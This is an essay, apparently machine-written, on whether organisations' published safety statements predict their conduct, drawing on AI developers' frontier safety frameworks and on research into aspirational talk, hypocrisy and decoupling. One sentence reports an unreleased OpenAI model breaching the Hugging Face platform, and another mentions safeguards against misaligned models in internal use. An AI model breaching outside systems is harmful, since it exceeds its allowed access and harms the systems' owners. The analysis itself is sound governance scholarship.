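# Do organisations' descriptions of their own safety practice predict what they do?

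## What a safety self-description is and what it could predict

Organisations that handle dangerous technology usually publish statements about how careful they are. Airlines, chemical manufacturers and nuclear operators do this, and the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have done so since 2023. A *safety self-description* is any statement by an organisation about its own safety identity, values, practices or commitments. *Conduct* is what the organisation observably does, such as testing a product, releasing it, restricting it or withholding it. Regulators, insurers, customers and job applicants can read the statements but can rarely watch the work, so it matters to them in practice whether the statements predict conduct.

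OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules. In it, the company promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level unless it adds protections that bring the risk down far enough. If OpenAI then releases a model, an outsider can't conclude much from the release, because OpenAI itself decides what is acceptable. According to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership approves or rejects them. Any release is compatible with the promise so long as the leadership judged the risk acceptable. For a while, a company that keeps finding its models safe would have the same record as one that has stopped looking hard. The promise still has some content, since OpenAI also says that it documents why it considers the risk acceptable. But how much the promise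 should change anyone's expectations about the next release depends first on what kind of statement it is.

### Four kinds of statement

An identity claim describes what an organisation is. "We are a safety company" is the plainest form, but developers often make the claim indirectly. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets out its rules for managing catastrophic risk in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). There it argues that if one developer paused alone, the least careful firms would set the field's pace, and "responsible developers" would fall too far behind to contribute useful safety research. Anthropic appears to count itself among the responsible developers. No single decision contradicts a claim like this, because a company can describe either a release or a delay as what a responsible developer would do.

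Stated values praise or rank safety without describing any practice. Anthropic calls mitigating the risks of its models "a top priority", and OpenAI titles a page on its website *Safety at every step*. A value affects what an organisation does only when it conflicts with something else the organisation wants, and "a top priority" doesn't specify what the other priorities are or which takes precedence.

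Reports of current practice, by contrast, are true or false when the organisation makes them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, reports that the company monitors its frontier models in all internal deployments that use tools, cuts its research clusters off from the internet, and holds back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. An auditor with access could check each of these claims. But they predict what the company will do later only if the practices continue. Anthropic tries to address this problem by promising that when it describes a protection in one of its periodic risk reports, it will either keep to the description or disclose the deviation.

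Commitments concern the future directly. A few are unconditional. Anthropic, for example, promises a risk report every three to six months, and anyone can check whether one appears. Promises to withhold a product nearly always depend on how dangerous the product is. According to the copy of the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies promised in May 2024 not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set with input from governments and others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was similarly conditional, ruling out training or deploying models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

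Other commitments depend on what rivals do. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model, roughly one that could automate AI research, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The obligation lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also commits to delaying where necessary to match its competitors' precautions, if all those with comparable models can argue strongly that they have contained catastrophic risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI may adjust its requirements after another provider releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not rise. Predicting conduct from commitments like these requires forecasting what rivals will do as well as what the company will do.

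These kinds overlap. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals that fall somewhere between values and promises. It describes them as "not hard commitments" but as public goals against which it will grade itself. Readers can also mistake one kind of commitment for another. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity by someone at Anthropic, maintains that the company had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones, but concedes that it was easy to think the commitments were more binding.

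### Predicting, causing and constituting

Careful words and careful conduct could go together in an industry for different reasons. Words *predict* conduct if knowing them improves an outsider's forecast of it. They *cause* it if the organisation would have acted differently without them. They partly *constitute* it if saying them is part of what makes the conduct the kind of act it is.

A safety self-description can predict what an organisation does without influencing it. For example, a laboratory's founders might have left a rival after an accident there, and they might now write about caution in the company brochure and hold back products that worry them. The brochure predicts the laboratory's caution because the same people produced both, but the laboratory would behave the same way without the brochure. A *selection effect* is a difference between organisations that make a claim and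 those that don't, where the difference existed before the claim was made. If firms that talk about safety turn out to be safer, a selection effect is the most obvious explanation other than the talk itself.

A safety self-description can change what a firm does without helping outsiders predict it. Anthropic claims that publishing its goals acts as a "forcing function" for work that would otherwise struggle against commercial priorities. Suppose that is right, and that the firms that publish such goals are the ones under the heaviest commercial pressure. Suppose also that these firms would withhold an unsafe product three times in ten if they published nothing, and that publishing raises this to five times in ten. Firms under less pressure publish nothing and withhold unsafe products five times in ten anyway. Publishing would then change what the first group does, but an outsider comparing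 the two groups would see no difference in how often they withhold unsafe products.

A statement can help constitute what a firm does without influencing or predicting it. Two firms might release the same flawed product on the same day, both over their engineers' objections, after one had promised not to. Even if the promise did not affect the decision, and such promises predict nothing across the industry, that firm has broken its word, and the promise is part of what makes its release a breach. Law can give words this role too. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) presents alongside the companies' own rules, requires large AI developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. A developer's own text therefore becomes part of the standard that determines whether its conduct is lawful.

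People who argue about corporate safety pledges often have evidence for one of these relations but draw a conclusion about another. A correlation between pledges and good behaviour doesn't prove that pledges work, and pledges may work even when there is no correlation.

### When a claim is informative

The outsider in the opening case mainly needs to predict what a firm will do, which requires comparing firms that make a claim with firms that do not. Suppose twenty firms each find that they have an unsafe product. Of the ten that had claimed they would withhold such a product, six do, compared with three of the ten that had made no claim. An outsider who does not know which group a firm belongs to should put its chance of withholding at nine in twenty, or 45 per cent. Learning that the firm made the claim should raise that estimate to 60 per cent, and learning that it did not should lower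 it to 30 per cent. A firm that makes the claim is therefore twice as likely to withhold as one that does not.

If six of the ten silent firms also withhold, with the other numbers unchanged, the chance is 60 per cent both before and after the outsider hears the claim. The claim still comes true just as often, but it no longer carries any information. If eight of the silent firms withhold, a firm that makes the claim is less likely to withhold than one that stays silent.

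| Hypothetical industry | Claimants that withhold | Silent firms that withhold | What the claim tells an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Withholding is twice as likely |
| B | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Nothing |
| C | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | Withholding is less likely |

Counting kept promises cannot show that the promises were informative unless someone also looks at firms that promised nothing. Small samples make this even harder to show. If the nine withholdings in industry A were distributed at random among its twenty firms, the claimants would still have six or more of them about 18% of the time. There are fewer than twenty leading AI developers, and most of them have made some version of the claim.

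The example also depends on every firm having had an unsafe product to withhold. A promise to withhold unsafe products is tested only when a firm has one. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that, on its evaluations, even its most advanced models without safeguards were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. If that was correct, none of its releases up to then had tested its promise to hold back models that reach that level of capability, and counting them as promises kept would overstate its record of keeping promises.

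The comparisons so far are between firms. Whether a single firm's conduct changes when its stated policy does is a separate question, and the answer can be different. Suppose a cautious firm and a reckless one each have settled habits and a safety policy that matches them. The policies perfectly distinguish the two, but if both firms rewrite their policies every year without changing their habits, the revisions predict nothing. Conversely, firms can look alike on average while each loosens its rules shortly before it takes a risk. For someone already watching one developer, predicting changes within a firm is more useful than predicting differences between firms. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, but not every revision is a useful test. Anthropic describes one of the 2026 revisions as mostly clarification, and a change of wording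 that alters no obligation reveals little about whether conduct follows policy.

### Frameworks, system cards and conduct

Most of the checkable statements AI developers make about their safety practice appear in two kinds of document. One is the *frontier safety framework*, a developer's published rules for testing its most capable models and responding to given levels of danger. A typical framework identifies a danger, such as help with biological weapons, and defines a capability threshold for it. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The developer tests each new model against the threshold. If the model reaches it, the framework requires safeguards on use and security for the model's weights, the numerical parameters anyone would need to run a stolen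 copy.

As of December 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a document: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All twelve describe safeguards on deployment and some form of accountability. Nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Since nearly every large developer now has a framework, having one does little to distinguish them, and any predictive value must lie in the contents, which vary greatly in precision. In the passages METR collects, xAI's criterion for deployment is that the model answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on biology and chemistry, while Google DeepMind asks whether safeguards have brought the risk to an appropriate and proportionate level. An outsider with the right test set could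 check whether xAI had met its criterion, but it is difficult to say what would count as Google DeepMind failing to meet its own.

The risks covered also vary, even between documents from the same company. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will handle persuasion risks outside that framework, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation among four risks it assesses. The documents also change over time. In August 2026, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

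A *system card* is the report a developer publishes with a particular model on its tests, risks and safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, notes that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests themselves, so readers have to look for them in the system cards. Anthropic's risk reports overlap with its system cards but cover all its publicly deployed models, and some internal ones, at a given date. Publishing a system card counts as conduct because outsiders can observe that a developer did it, and when, but the card's contents are mostly self-description. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute for AI governance, welcomes the risk reports for their transparency but notes that they still largely rely on self-reporting. Checking a framework against a system card therefore largely means comparing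 two statements by the same company.

The conduct that matters most is what a developer does with a finished model, and there are many options between full release and complete withholding. Microsoft's framework, in METR's excerpts, provides for a first release to selected groups of trusted users, and G42's provides for restricted deployment when the necessary safeguards cannot be achieved. Scoring only whether a model was released would miss most of these decisions.

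Internal use should count too, because a model can do damage before any customer uses it. An unreleased OpenAI model breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, The Free Press Journal reported. Some rules already cover internal use. OpenAI requires safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, before large-scale internal deployment of systems that reach its "High" threshold for cybersecurity, and Senate Bill 53 covers decisions to use a model extensively inside the company. A developer whose staff run a model at scale has therefore deployed it in one sense, even while withholding it from the public. Withholding a model is also not always a sign of caution. A company may lack the computing power to serve it or have a better one nearly ready, so a company's conduct needs interpretation as much as its statements do.

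Researchers have held three different expectations about how organisations' self-descriptions relate to their practice. On the *constitutive view*, an organisation's talk about itself helps shape it, so a company that keeps describing itself as careful tends to become more careful. Researchers who study *decoupling*, a lasting gap between formal policy and daily practice, expect the descriptions to satisfy outside audiences while the work goes on much as before. Economists who study signalling look at what an organisation would lose by breaking a statement. If it loses nothing by making or breaking the statement, they treat it as *cheap talk*, from which an outsider should usually learn little.

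## The view that organisations become what they say they are

The constitutive view holds that members' beliefs about their organisation affect what they notice and do, and that the organisation's public statements affect both those beliefs and what other people demand of it. If both claims are right, even a company that exaggerates its caution at first should come to match its description.

### What members believe about their organisation

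The usual definition of an organisation's identity comes from Stuart Albert and David Whetten, who in 1985 described it as what members hold to be central, enduring and distinctive about the organisation. The staff of a teaching hospital, for example, would expect it to keep training doctors under a new director, and would resist closing the training wards more than closing the canteen. Identity in this sense is a shared belief, and the hospital's brochure may describe it inaccurately.

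Jane Dutton and Janet Dukerich's 1991 study is a frequently cited example of such a belief shaping conduct. They interviewed managers and employees at the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which runs airports, bridges, tunnels and a large Manhattan bus terminal. Hollingsworth's *Real World Case Study*, a summary for students, lists the descriptions they heard most often. Staff saw the Port Authority as a body of technical professionals, not a social services agency. They also thought it was ethical, better than others at providing transport, devoted to the region, good at fixing things and like a family.

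From 1982, growing numbers of homeless people sheltered in the bus terminal, which the Port Authority had just enlarged and refurbished. The terminal's managers treated homelessness as a police matter and used a law against loitering to evict people. By 1985 there were homeless people in the airports and the World Trade Center too, and managers had to budget for the problem. They still wanted to remove homeless people, but those running the bus terminal now looked for social services agencies that would take them.

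In 1987 the city repealed the loitering law, crack cocaine increased homelessness, and the police union, in a contract dispute, fed the press unflattering stories about the Port Authority. People began to complain of inhumane evictions. The Port Authority set up a central team and paid for research. By 1988 its leaders were calling homelessness a regional problem and funding two drop-in centres. When the municipal authorities balked at running the centres, Port Authority staff grew resigned to dealing with homeless people themselves, and began to feel heroic about it. By 1989 the organisation saw itself as a "quiet advocate" for the homeless.

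The beliefs that Dutton and Dukerich recorded fit this history fairly well. People who think they work for a transport agency would naturally call the police, and then somebody else's social workers. People who also think of themselves as ethical and good at fixing things would find the press stories hard to bear, and might well step in when nobody else would run the centres. But the same traits fit both responses, so in 1982 an outsider could have used them to forecast either evictions or drop-in centres. Much of what changed in between was outside the organisation: the law, the drug trade and the newspapers. Identity may be better at explaining why bad press led this organisation to build the centres than at explaining when it acted. And because Dutton and Dukerich studied a single organisation, their work can't show how a transport agency with a different self-image would have handled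 the same problem.

The employees' beliefs were also not public statements. Extending the constitutive view from identity to safety self-descriptions requires an explanation of how public statements change what an organisation is or does.

### Doing things by saying them

People who hold this view draw on the philosopher J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). Austin noticed that people perform some acts simply by speaking. A priest who pronounces a couple married in the proper ceremony is marrying them, not reporting a marriage that happened elsewhere. Apologies, warnings and promises work in a similar way. Austin called such utterances performatives. At first he contrasted them with plain descriptions, but he later gave up the sharp distinction because describing is also something people do.

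*Talk-action Dynamics* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2021) applies Austin's scheme to companies. If the head of an AI company announced that outside experts would test every new model before release, Austin would separate saying the sentence (the locutionary act) from the commitment the speaker makes by saying it (the illocutionary act). He would also distinguish the effects on listeners (the perlocutionary act), such as a manager booking the testers or a journalist asking for their names. Whether the commitment takes effect depends on what he called felicity conditions. For example, the speaker needs the authority to make it and the setting has to be appropriate, so the same announcement by an intern at a party would misfire.

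Austin also expected the speaker to have the right intentions, and his student John Searle set a similar sincerity condition. Christensen and colleagues drop this condition because outsiders can rarely tell what a spokesperson is thinking, and a statement can succeed even if it is insincere. A chief executive who privately doubts a safety pledge has still made it, and staff and critics can still hold the company to it.

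*Performativity* is the capacity of a statement to bring about what it describes. Koep (2018), in *Probing Aspirational Talk in CSR Communication*, states the strong version, in which talk about aspirations is a form of action that "produces the effect it names". This is literally true of a wedding, but whether it is true of a company that announces that it is careful is the point in dispute. In Austin's theory, speech is most clearly action in cases such as promising. A promise is still a promise if nobody acts on it, so these cases imply nothing about the later conduct that outsiders want to forecast. That conduct is one of the perlocutionary effects of speech, which depend on other people. Christensen and his co-authors concede this. They complain that scholars who insist that talk is action have neglected how talk leads to action, and they observe that people who demand action are rarely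 asking for more talk.

Some researchers make a bolder claim, that communication constitutes organisations. An organisation acts only when somebody signs, orders or speaks on its behalf, and its roles and lines of authority last only as long as people keep invoking them. *Formative Perspectives on the Relation Between CSR Communication and CSR Practices* (Schoeneborn, Morsing and Crane, 2020) describes a version by François Cooren, who compares the organisation to a ventriloquist's dummy. It exists because people speak through it, but the character it has acquired makes some lines more likely than others. On this account, a company's safety policy is part of what the company is. That may be right, but the communication that makes up a company could be careless. Predicting what the company will do therefore requires knowing which statements change later decisions, and in what order.

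Schoeneborn and his co-authors sort research on corporate social responsibility (CSR), meaning companies' social, environmental and ethical efforts, by how it orders talk and action. In what they call *walking-to-talk*, a company acts first and then describes its actions, and the description affects what it does next. At the drug maker Novo Nordisk, for example, responsibility managers acted as internal activists, describing the firm's programmes in ways that gave colleagues a new understanding of what responsibility meant there. Saying little can also affect practice, as when hotels under-reported their environmental work to avoid making holidaymakers feel guilty, and so entrenched a cautious version of that work. In *talking-to-walk*, the statement comes first and the practice may follow. In *t(w)alking*, researchers do not separate the two, because they regard a practice as something people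 continually produce by communicating.

A company's new announcement gives an outsider reason to revise a forecast of its conduct only under talking-to-walk, where talk leads to action. If the company acted first, its report mostly reveals existing habits, though it could still predict conduct because habits persist. Researchers who treat talk and practice as one thing leave no separate practice for talk to predict.

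### Why a gap between words and practice might help

The best-known argument for talking-to-walk is in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), where Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen defend *aspirational talk*, meaning public statements of ideals that an organisation does not yet live up to. Most writers on corporate responsibility had treated the gap between ideal and practice as a fault to eliminate. Christensen and his colleagues' case for tolerating the gap, with its steps filled in from their later papers, is roughly as follows.

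1. People can change a situation by talking as well as describe it, as they do when they promise.
2. An organisation that takes on a complex ideal such as sustainability seldom knows at the start what the ideal requires. Its members have to talk in order to find out, so their early words will outrun their practice.
3. When a company addresses the public, its own members are listening, and they may be its most attentive audience.
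4. People expect organisations to do what they say. A public ideal therefore gives employees and critics something to hold against present practice.
5. Under that pressure, an organisation may bring its practice closer to the ideal. It would have been less likely to do so if it had claimed only what it already did.

On this view, gaps between what organisations say and what they do are not necessarily bad and can stimulate improvement. A rule that companies may describe only what they already do would make their descriptions more accurate, but by this argument it would also remove a source of pressure to improve.

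This view depends on companies responding to the pressure by changing their practice, and the organisation theorist Nils Brunsson expects many of them not to. He regards hypocrisy as a normal way of coping with incompatible demands. A company satisfies some people with talk and others with action, so talk in one direction compensates for action in the other. For instance, if managers set up a council for gender equality, everyone may feel reassured that somebody is dealing with the problem, and the managers can put off doing anything about it. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2020), in *Timely Hypocrisy?*, accept that this happens but argue that Brunsson looks at too short a period and underrates the chance that talk will shape action later.

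The two sides could agree about the gap between what a company says and does this year, yet disagree about what it will do in ten years. The cases that Christensen and colleagues cite support both views. They report research by Sharon Livesey and Julie Graham on Shell, where talk about sustainable development drew the company into dialogue with its critics and eventually led it to change some of what it did. But they also use Shell's more recent ideal of net zero emissions as an example of lofty talk that seems inconsistent with its business. Their example of failure, which Brunsson could cite in support of his own view, is the chocolate industry. Hershey, Mars, Nestlé and Toms all declared their support for ending child slavery, while cheap cocoa from West Africa continued to depend on child labour.

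### From a public ideal to changed practice

Christensen and colleagues have since tried to specify when talk is likely to lead to action. Their 2021 paper describes four modalities of aspirational talk, each with different expectations about action. *Exploration* is talk that nobody expects to lead directly to action, as in a brainstorming session. A firm can protect it by letting one department discuss ideals that other departments ignore, although people there eventually lose patience if no action follows.

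*Formulation* means putting an ideal into official words, which senior managers usually do. They tend to choose vague words because people who disagree with each other can all accept them. OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an "acceptable" level is vague in this way. But an organisation may not be able to control how others use its vague words. After BP adopted the slogan "Beyond Petroleum", parodists mocked it and campaigners used it to press the company to phase out fossil fuels.

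*Implementation* is talk that audiences expect an organisation to act on, and *evaluation* is talk about whether it did. A company that has fallen short may stay silent, deny it, say that new information made the change necessary, blame circumstances, or accept responsibility and promise to do better. The modalities can recur in any order, so a company may be making excuses for breaking one pledge while drafting another.

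People who hold this view expect talk to change practice mainly during implementation. One of several ways it could do so is by changing who works at the organisation. Suppose a laboratory announces that it will release no model until its safety team approves. People who care about safety apply, people who find such rules tiresome go elsewhere, and some of the recruits later join the safety team. The announcement would then have caused part of the difference between the laboratory's staff and a rival's. But recruits change practice only if they gain influence, and a company can hire people who believe in safety to write papers while others decide about releases.

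AI developers can recruit from an unusually well-organised community of people committed to AI safety. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes how this community grew out of effective altruism (a movement concerned with doing the most good with limited resources), concern for the distant future, and the study of risks to humanity's survival. Its members sustain it through web forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and they have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. Ahmed and colleagues argue that moral conviction and claims to knowledge are fused in the community's culture, so it's plausible that a laboratory's safety language attracts people who will take it seriously. But the paper doesn't examine release decisions at the companies that employ these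 people, so it doesn't show how much they change what a company does.

Employees can also quote the announcement in arguments with each other. An engineer who wants to delay a release can say that the company promised to wait for approval, and a manager who disagrees then has to argue against the company's published promise as well as against her. This strengthens her case, but the manager may reply that the team's objection is minor and that the promise was never meant for such cases, and he may still have the authority to decide.

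Outsiders, too, can quote what an organisation has announced. Christensen and his co-authors summarise research by Koep, who found that ambitious claims left people in the Irish food industry uneasy and afraid of failing. She argued that the discomfort motivated them to work harder towards their goals.

Answering critics can then commit a company further. If a journalist asks who sits on its safety team, the company may publish the names. If a regulator asks what happens when the team objects, the company may promise that managers will not overrule it. The company can give such answers easily but would find them awkward to withdraw. Patrick Haack, Dennis Schoeneborn and Christopher Wickert called this process *creeping commitment*. They used *moral entrapment* for the position of organisations whose own statements have created obligations they can't easily disown.

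### Fieldwork on banks and strategy documents

Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert developed those ideas in a 2012 study of banks that had adopted the Equator Principles, a responsibility standard for lenders to large projects around the world. They examined the stories people told about the standard as banks adopted it. Campaigning organisations accused the banks of greenwashing, using the standard to look responsible without changing much. The banks responded with more and more public promises to implement it in greater depth. According to a summary by Schoeneborn and colleagues, this talk ultimately led the banks to become more involved in responsible practice.

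This is probably the best example of creeping commitment, but it is hard to tell how much the banks' own words contributed. Campaigners were pressing them, and might have won similar changes from banks that had signed nothing. Holders of the view would reasonably answer that signing made the banks easier to accuse, but testing this would require banks that faced the same campaigns without having adopted the standard. Schoeneborn was also an author of both the study and the favourable summary. Christensen and his co-authors, who are sympathetic, describe the result more cautiously. They say that aspirations *may* become binding, and they decline to treat such findings as representative of responsibility talk in general.

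Penttilä (2020), in *Aspirational Talk in Strategy Texts*, followed a single case for much longer, studying strategy processes that took place every two years over 20 years. Responsibility goals entered the official strategy documents during dealings with outside stakeholders. In later rounds, managers elaborated the goals and extended them to new areas of the business, and later communications included evaluations of them. Penttilä concludes that planning routines can establish and sustain aspirations.

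These goals grew, although a cynic might have expected them to disappear once they had served their purpose with outsiders. This is evidence that an organisation's words can influence its later words for a long time. It is less clear whether they also influence practice. Schoeneborn and his co-authors read the study as showing that talk transformed both later talk and later practice, but the findings that Penttilä highlights are mostly about texts. A goal that managers carry from one strategy paper to the next may have made other things happen in the business, but its survival alone does not establish that.

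Schoeneborn and his co-authors acknowledged in their review that there had been relatively few empirical studies of this kind. Those studies were designed to show how talk could lead to action, not to measure how often it does. Neither the Equator Principles study nor Penttilä's includes a comparison with organisations that stayed silent.

### Whether the view could turn out to be false

One objection is that the view is true by definition. Suppose employees tell an interviewer that their organisation is one that fixes things. They probably think so because they have seen it fix things. If this identity then predicts how the organisation handles its next problem, the interviewer may have found only that an organisation which fixed things in the past goes on fixing them, and the employees' view of it might have added nothing. Similarly, Port Authority staff came to see their organisation as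 a quiet advocate for the homeless after it had funded the drop-in centres, so that part of its identity can't have predicted the funding.

Researchers can avoid this circularity by measuring self-description separately from the conduct that follows it. They would record what an organisation said about itself on a given date, account for what it had done up to then, and test whether the statement improved their forecast of what it did next. Published statements suit this better than interviews because they are dated, and changing them in hindsight leaves two versions to compare.

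Gioia, Schultz and Corley (2000), in *Organizational identity, image, and adaptive instability*, argue that an organisation's identity is not enduring but shifts because identity and image influence each other, and that this instability helps organisations to change. If they are right, what an organisation says about itself has more scope to change what it is. But any description of its identity will also go out of date sooner, which makes such descriptions a worse basis for long-term forecasts.

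Another objection is that no outcome seems to count against the view. If a company improves after making an ambitious statement, supporters can credit the statement, and if it does not, they can say that the improvement is still to come. In *Timely Hypocrisy?* Christensen and his co-authors find potential for better conduct even in delays, evasions and self-flattering versions of company history. They suggest that a company that publicly justifies a delay is still acknowledging the goal, and that one that tries to distance itself from its past at least wants a better reputation. They may be right, but if both a kept deadline and an excuse for missing one are signs that talk is working, the theory cannot be used to predict which will happen.

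People who hold this view can reply that they name conditions under which talk fails to lead to action. They expect an organisation to act on an aspiration when somebody with recognised authority states it publicly, and when employees or outsiders notice the gap between words and practice and demand that the organisation close it. The demands have to be strong enough to matter, but people also have to tolerate the gap for a while. Vague language may help managers agree on an ideal, but it gets in the way once they have to carry it out. If organisations announce too many ambitions, audiences get bored or disillusioned and stop expecting action, which Christensen and his co-authors call aspirational inflation.

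Aspirational talk can also do damage inside the organisation. *When Aspirational Talk Backfires*, a qualitative study of an award-winning cosmetics company, found that high aspirations raised employees' moral expectations, which could lead them to see a mismatch between the company's words and actions as hypocrisy. In *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk*, Winkler, Etter and Castelló theorise that a company's members scrutinise it when it keeps trying to persuade itself of its own virtue, and disengage if it carries on regardless. They argue that, to avoid this, the company has to accept disagreement and restate its aspirations in light of what responsible practice means to the people doing the work.

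Peter Fleming and Subhabrata Bobby Banerjee, who are not among the proponents of aspirational talk, also stress that words change organisations only under certain conditions. In *When performativity fails* (2016), they criticise management scholars who hope to change organisations by changing how managers talk, and argue that these scholars misread the theory they rely on. Austin's priest can marry people because a church and a legal system give him the authority to do so. A vice-president for safety who announces that the company will put caution before revenue may have no comparable authority, especially if the people who set budgets and bonuses did not agree to it.

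These conditions make the view testable only if researchers check them before they know how a case turned out. Christensen and his co-authors write that aspirations need "optimal pressure" from stakeholders, but anyone can decide afterwards that the pressure on a disappointing company was too weak or too strong. Revised policies are hard to interpret for a similar reason. On Winkler, Etter and Castelló's account, Anthropic's repeated rewriting of its safety policy could be a healthy sign that the company is working out what its ideal requires. Christensen and his co-authors would see some rewriting as a company making excuses for falling short. An outsider would have to decide in advance how to tell the two apart, perhaps by checking whether each new version requires more or less of the company in the same situation.

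One test of the view would compare two groups of companies that had similar records and faced the same laws and campaigns. In the first group, leaders publicly committed, with critics watching, to adopt a specific safety practice by a stated date. The second group did not yet follow the practice either, but announced nothing. If the first group had moved no closer to the practice by that date than the second, the view would have failed in a case where its holders expect it to succeed. If the first group had moved less, Brunsson's account would be more plausible. It would also count against the view if companies improved at the same rate whether they kept, weakened or withdrew their statements.

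None of the fieldwork described here took place inside an AI developer, so applying its results to one relies on analogy with banks, food producers and an oil company. Anthropic's claim that publishing goals acts as a "forcing function" resembles the constitutive view, but it is the company's account of itself. Christensen and his co-authors recommend that researchers follow a single aspiration from the first discussions to the final excuses. At an AI developer, researchers would attend the meetings where staff decide whether to release a model, note who appeals to the published policy, and count how often those people get their way.

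## The view that stated policy and practice come apart

A researcher who sat in on those release meetings might find that nobody mentioned the published policy. The staff may always have seen it as a document for regulators and customers. Or they may have believed they were following it, although years of small decisions about which risks were acceptable had changed how they interpreted it. The gap between policy and practice would look much the same to an outsider in either case. But managers who adopt a policy for show know that the gap exists, while people who have gradually moved away from a policy can still sincerely describe themselves as careful.

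### Adopting what outsiders expect

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, gave the classic account of policies that organisations adopt for outsiders. They proposed that many departments, rules and procedures exist because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as proper. Most theorists had assumed that organisations have these structures to coordinate complicated work, but researchers who watched the work kept finding broken rules and unimplemented decisions. Meyer and Rowan called the beliefs behind the structures myths, because people take them for granted without checking whether they improve results. An organisation that adopts the expected structures gains legitimacy and money, and is more likely to survive, even if the structures do nothing for its work. In one of their examples, safety became a public issue with its own laws and professionals, and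 organisations then added safety programmes and hired the professionals.

These structures are hard to work by, because general rules fit particular cases badly and different outsiders want incompatible things. An organisation could refuse to adopt the structures or admit that they don't fit, but it would lose support either way. It could also promise reform, as in aspirational talk, but Meyer and Rowan thought this would discredit its present arrangements. Instead, they argued, organisations keep the work separate from the structures. Managers leave the work to professionals, state goals vaguely and avoid collecting data on results, as when hospitals try to ignore their cure rates. Inspections become ceremonial, and everyone inside and outside assumes in good faith that everyone else is doing their job.

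Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud. Committed staff often work hard behind the scenes to keep an organisation running, so a laboratory could ignore its official risk procedure and still be careful. Decoupling makes a policy a poor guide to practice, whether the practice is better or worse than the policy. If Meyer and Rowan are right, organisations in the same industry should have similar policies but quite different practices. AI developers' safety frameworks do share many parts, but they would also look alike if the developers had all copied a good idea.

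Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where outsiders can't easily judge the product. A car buyer can inspect a car, but what a school or research unit produces is hard to evaluate. Safety is even harder to judge, because a year without accidents looks the same whether it came from care or luck.

In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), Nils Brunsson argues that formal decisions, like talk, can compensate for action. If campaigners want an AI company to slow down and investors want it to speed up, the board can vote for a stricter review while the product teams keep to the schedule. The vote may satisfy the campaigners and so make action less likely, although people usually expect a decision to lead to action. Nobody has to lie for this to happen, because the people who vote for the review aren't the ones who release the products.

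On Meyer and Rowan's view, what a company says about safety is merely disconnected from what it does, so outsiders can learn nothing from a safety claim. For Brunsson, the talk compensates for the practice, which would make an emphatic claim a bad sign, as in the hypothetical industry where firms that made no safety claims withheld unsafe products more often than firms that did. One could look for compensation by checking whether a company talks more about safety just after taking a risk. The result would be ambiguous, though, because a company alarmed by the risk might also talk more about safety and then behave better.

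### Following a policy that does not work

In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell reviewed this research in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* and distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation does not carry out its policy, or routinely breaks it. In means-ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but the policy does not achieve its stated purpose. Bromley and Powell argued that means-ends decoupling was becoming more common because auditors and regulators increasingly check whether organisations do what their policies require. They expected it to leave organisations with more complicated structures, constant reforms and fewer resources for their main work.

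For example, a developer might promise to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and run the test every time. If the test missed the kinds of help that matter most, the developer would have kept its promise without making anyone safer. Its stated policy would accurately predict what it did, and an auditor who checked only for compliance would find nothing wrong.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise much of the auditing and documentation of AI models as risk-reduction rituals that nobody has validated. They also describe a model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients. Its developers were explicitly concerned about bias, but they measured how ill people were by the cost of their past care. Because Black patients in the United States spend less on care for equivalent conditions, the model underestimated their needs.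 The developers' concern was evidently real, so a more sincere statement of values would not have helped.

### Share buybacks that companies announced and did not make

Most studies of decoupling cover only a few organisations, because researchers have to observe both the policy and the work. Share buybacks are an exception, since outsiders can count both the shares a company plans to buy and those it actually buys. In the 1980s, investors were pressing American managers to return spare cash to shareholders instead of spending it on expansion or perks. A board could respond by approving a plan to buy back a stated number of the company's shares. The plan had no schedule, and the company could buy few shares or none.

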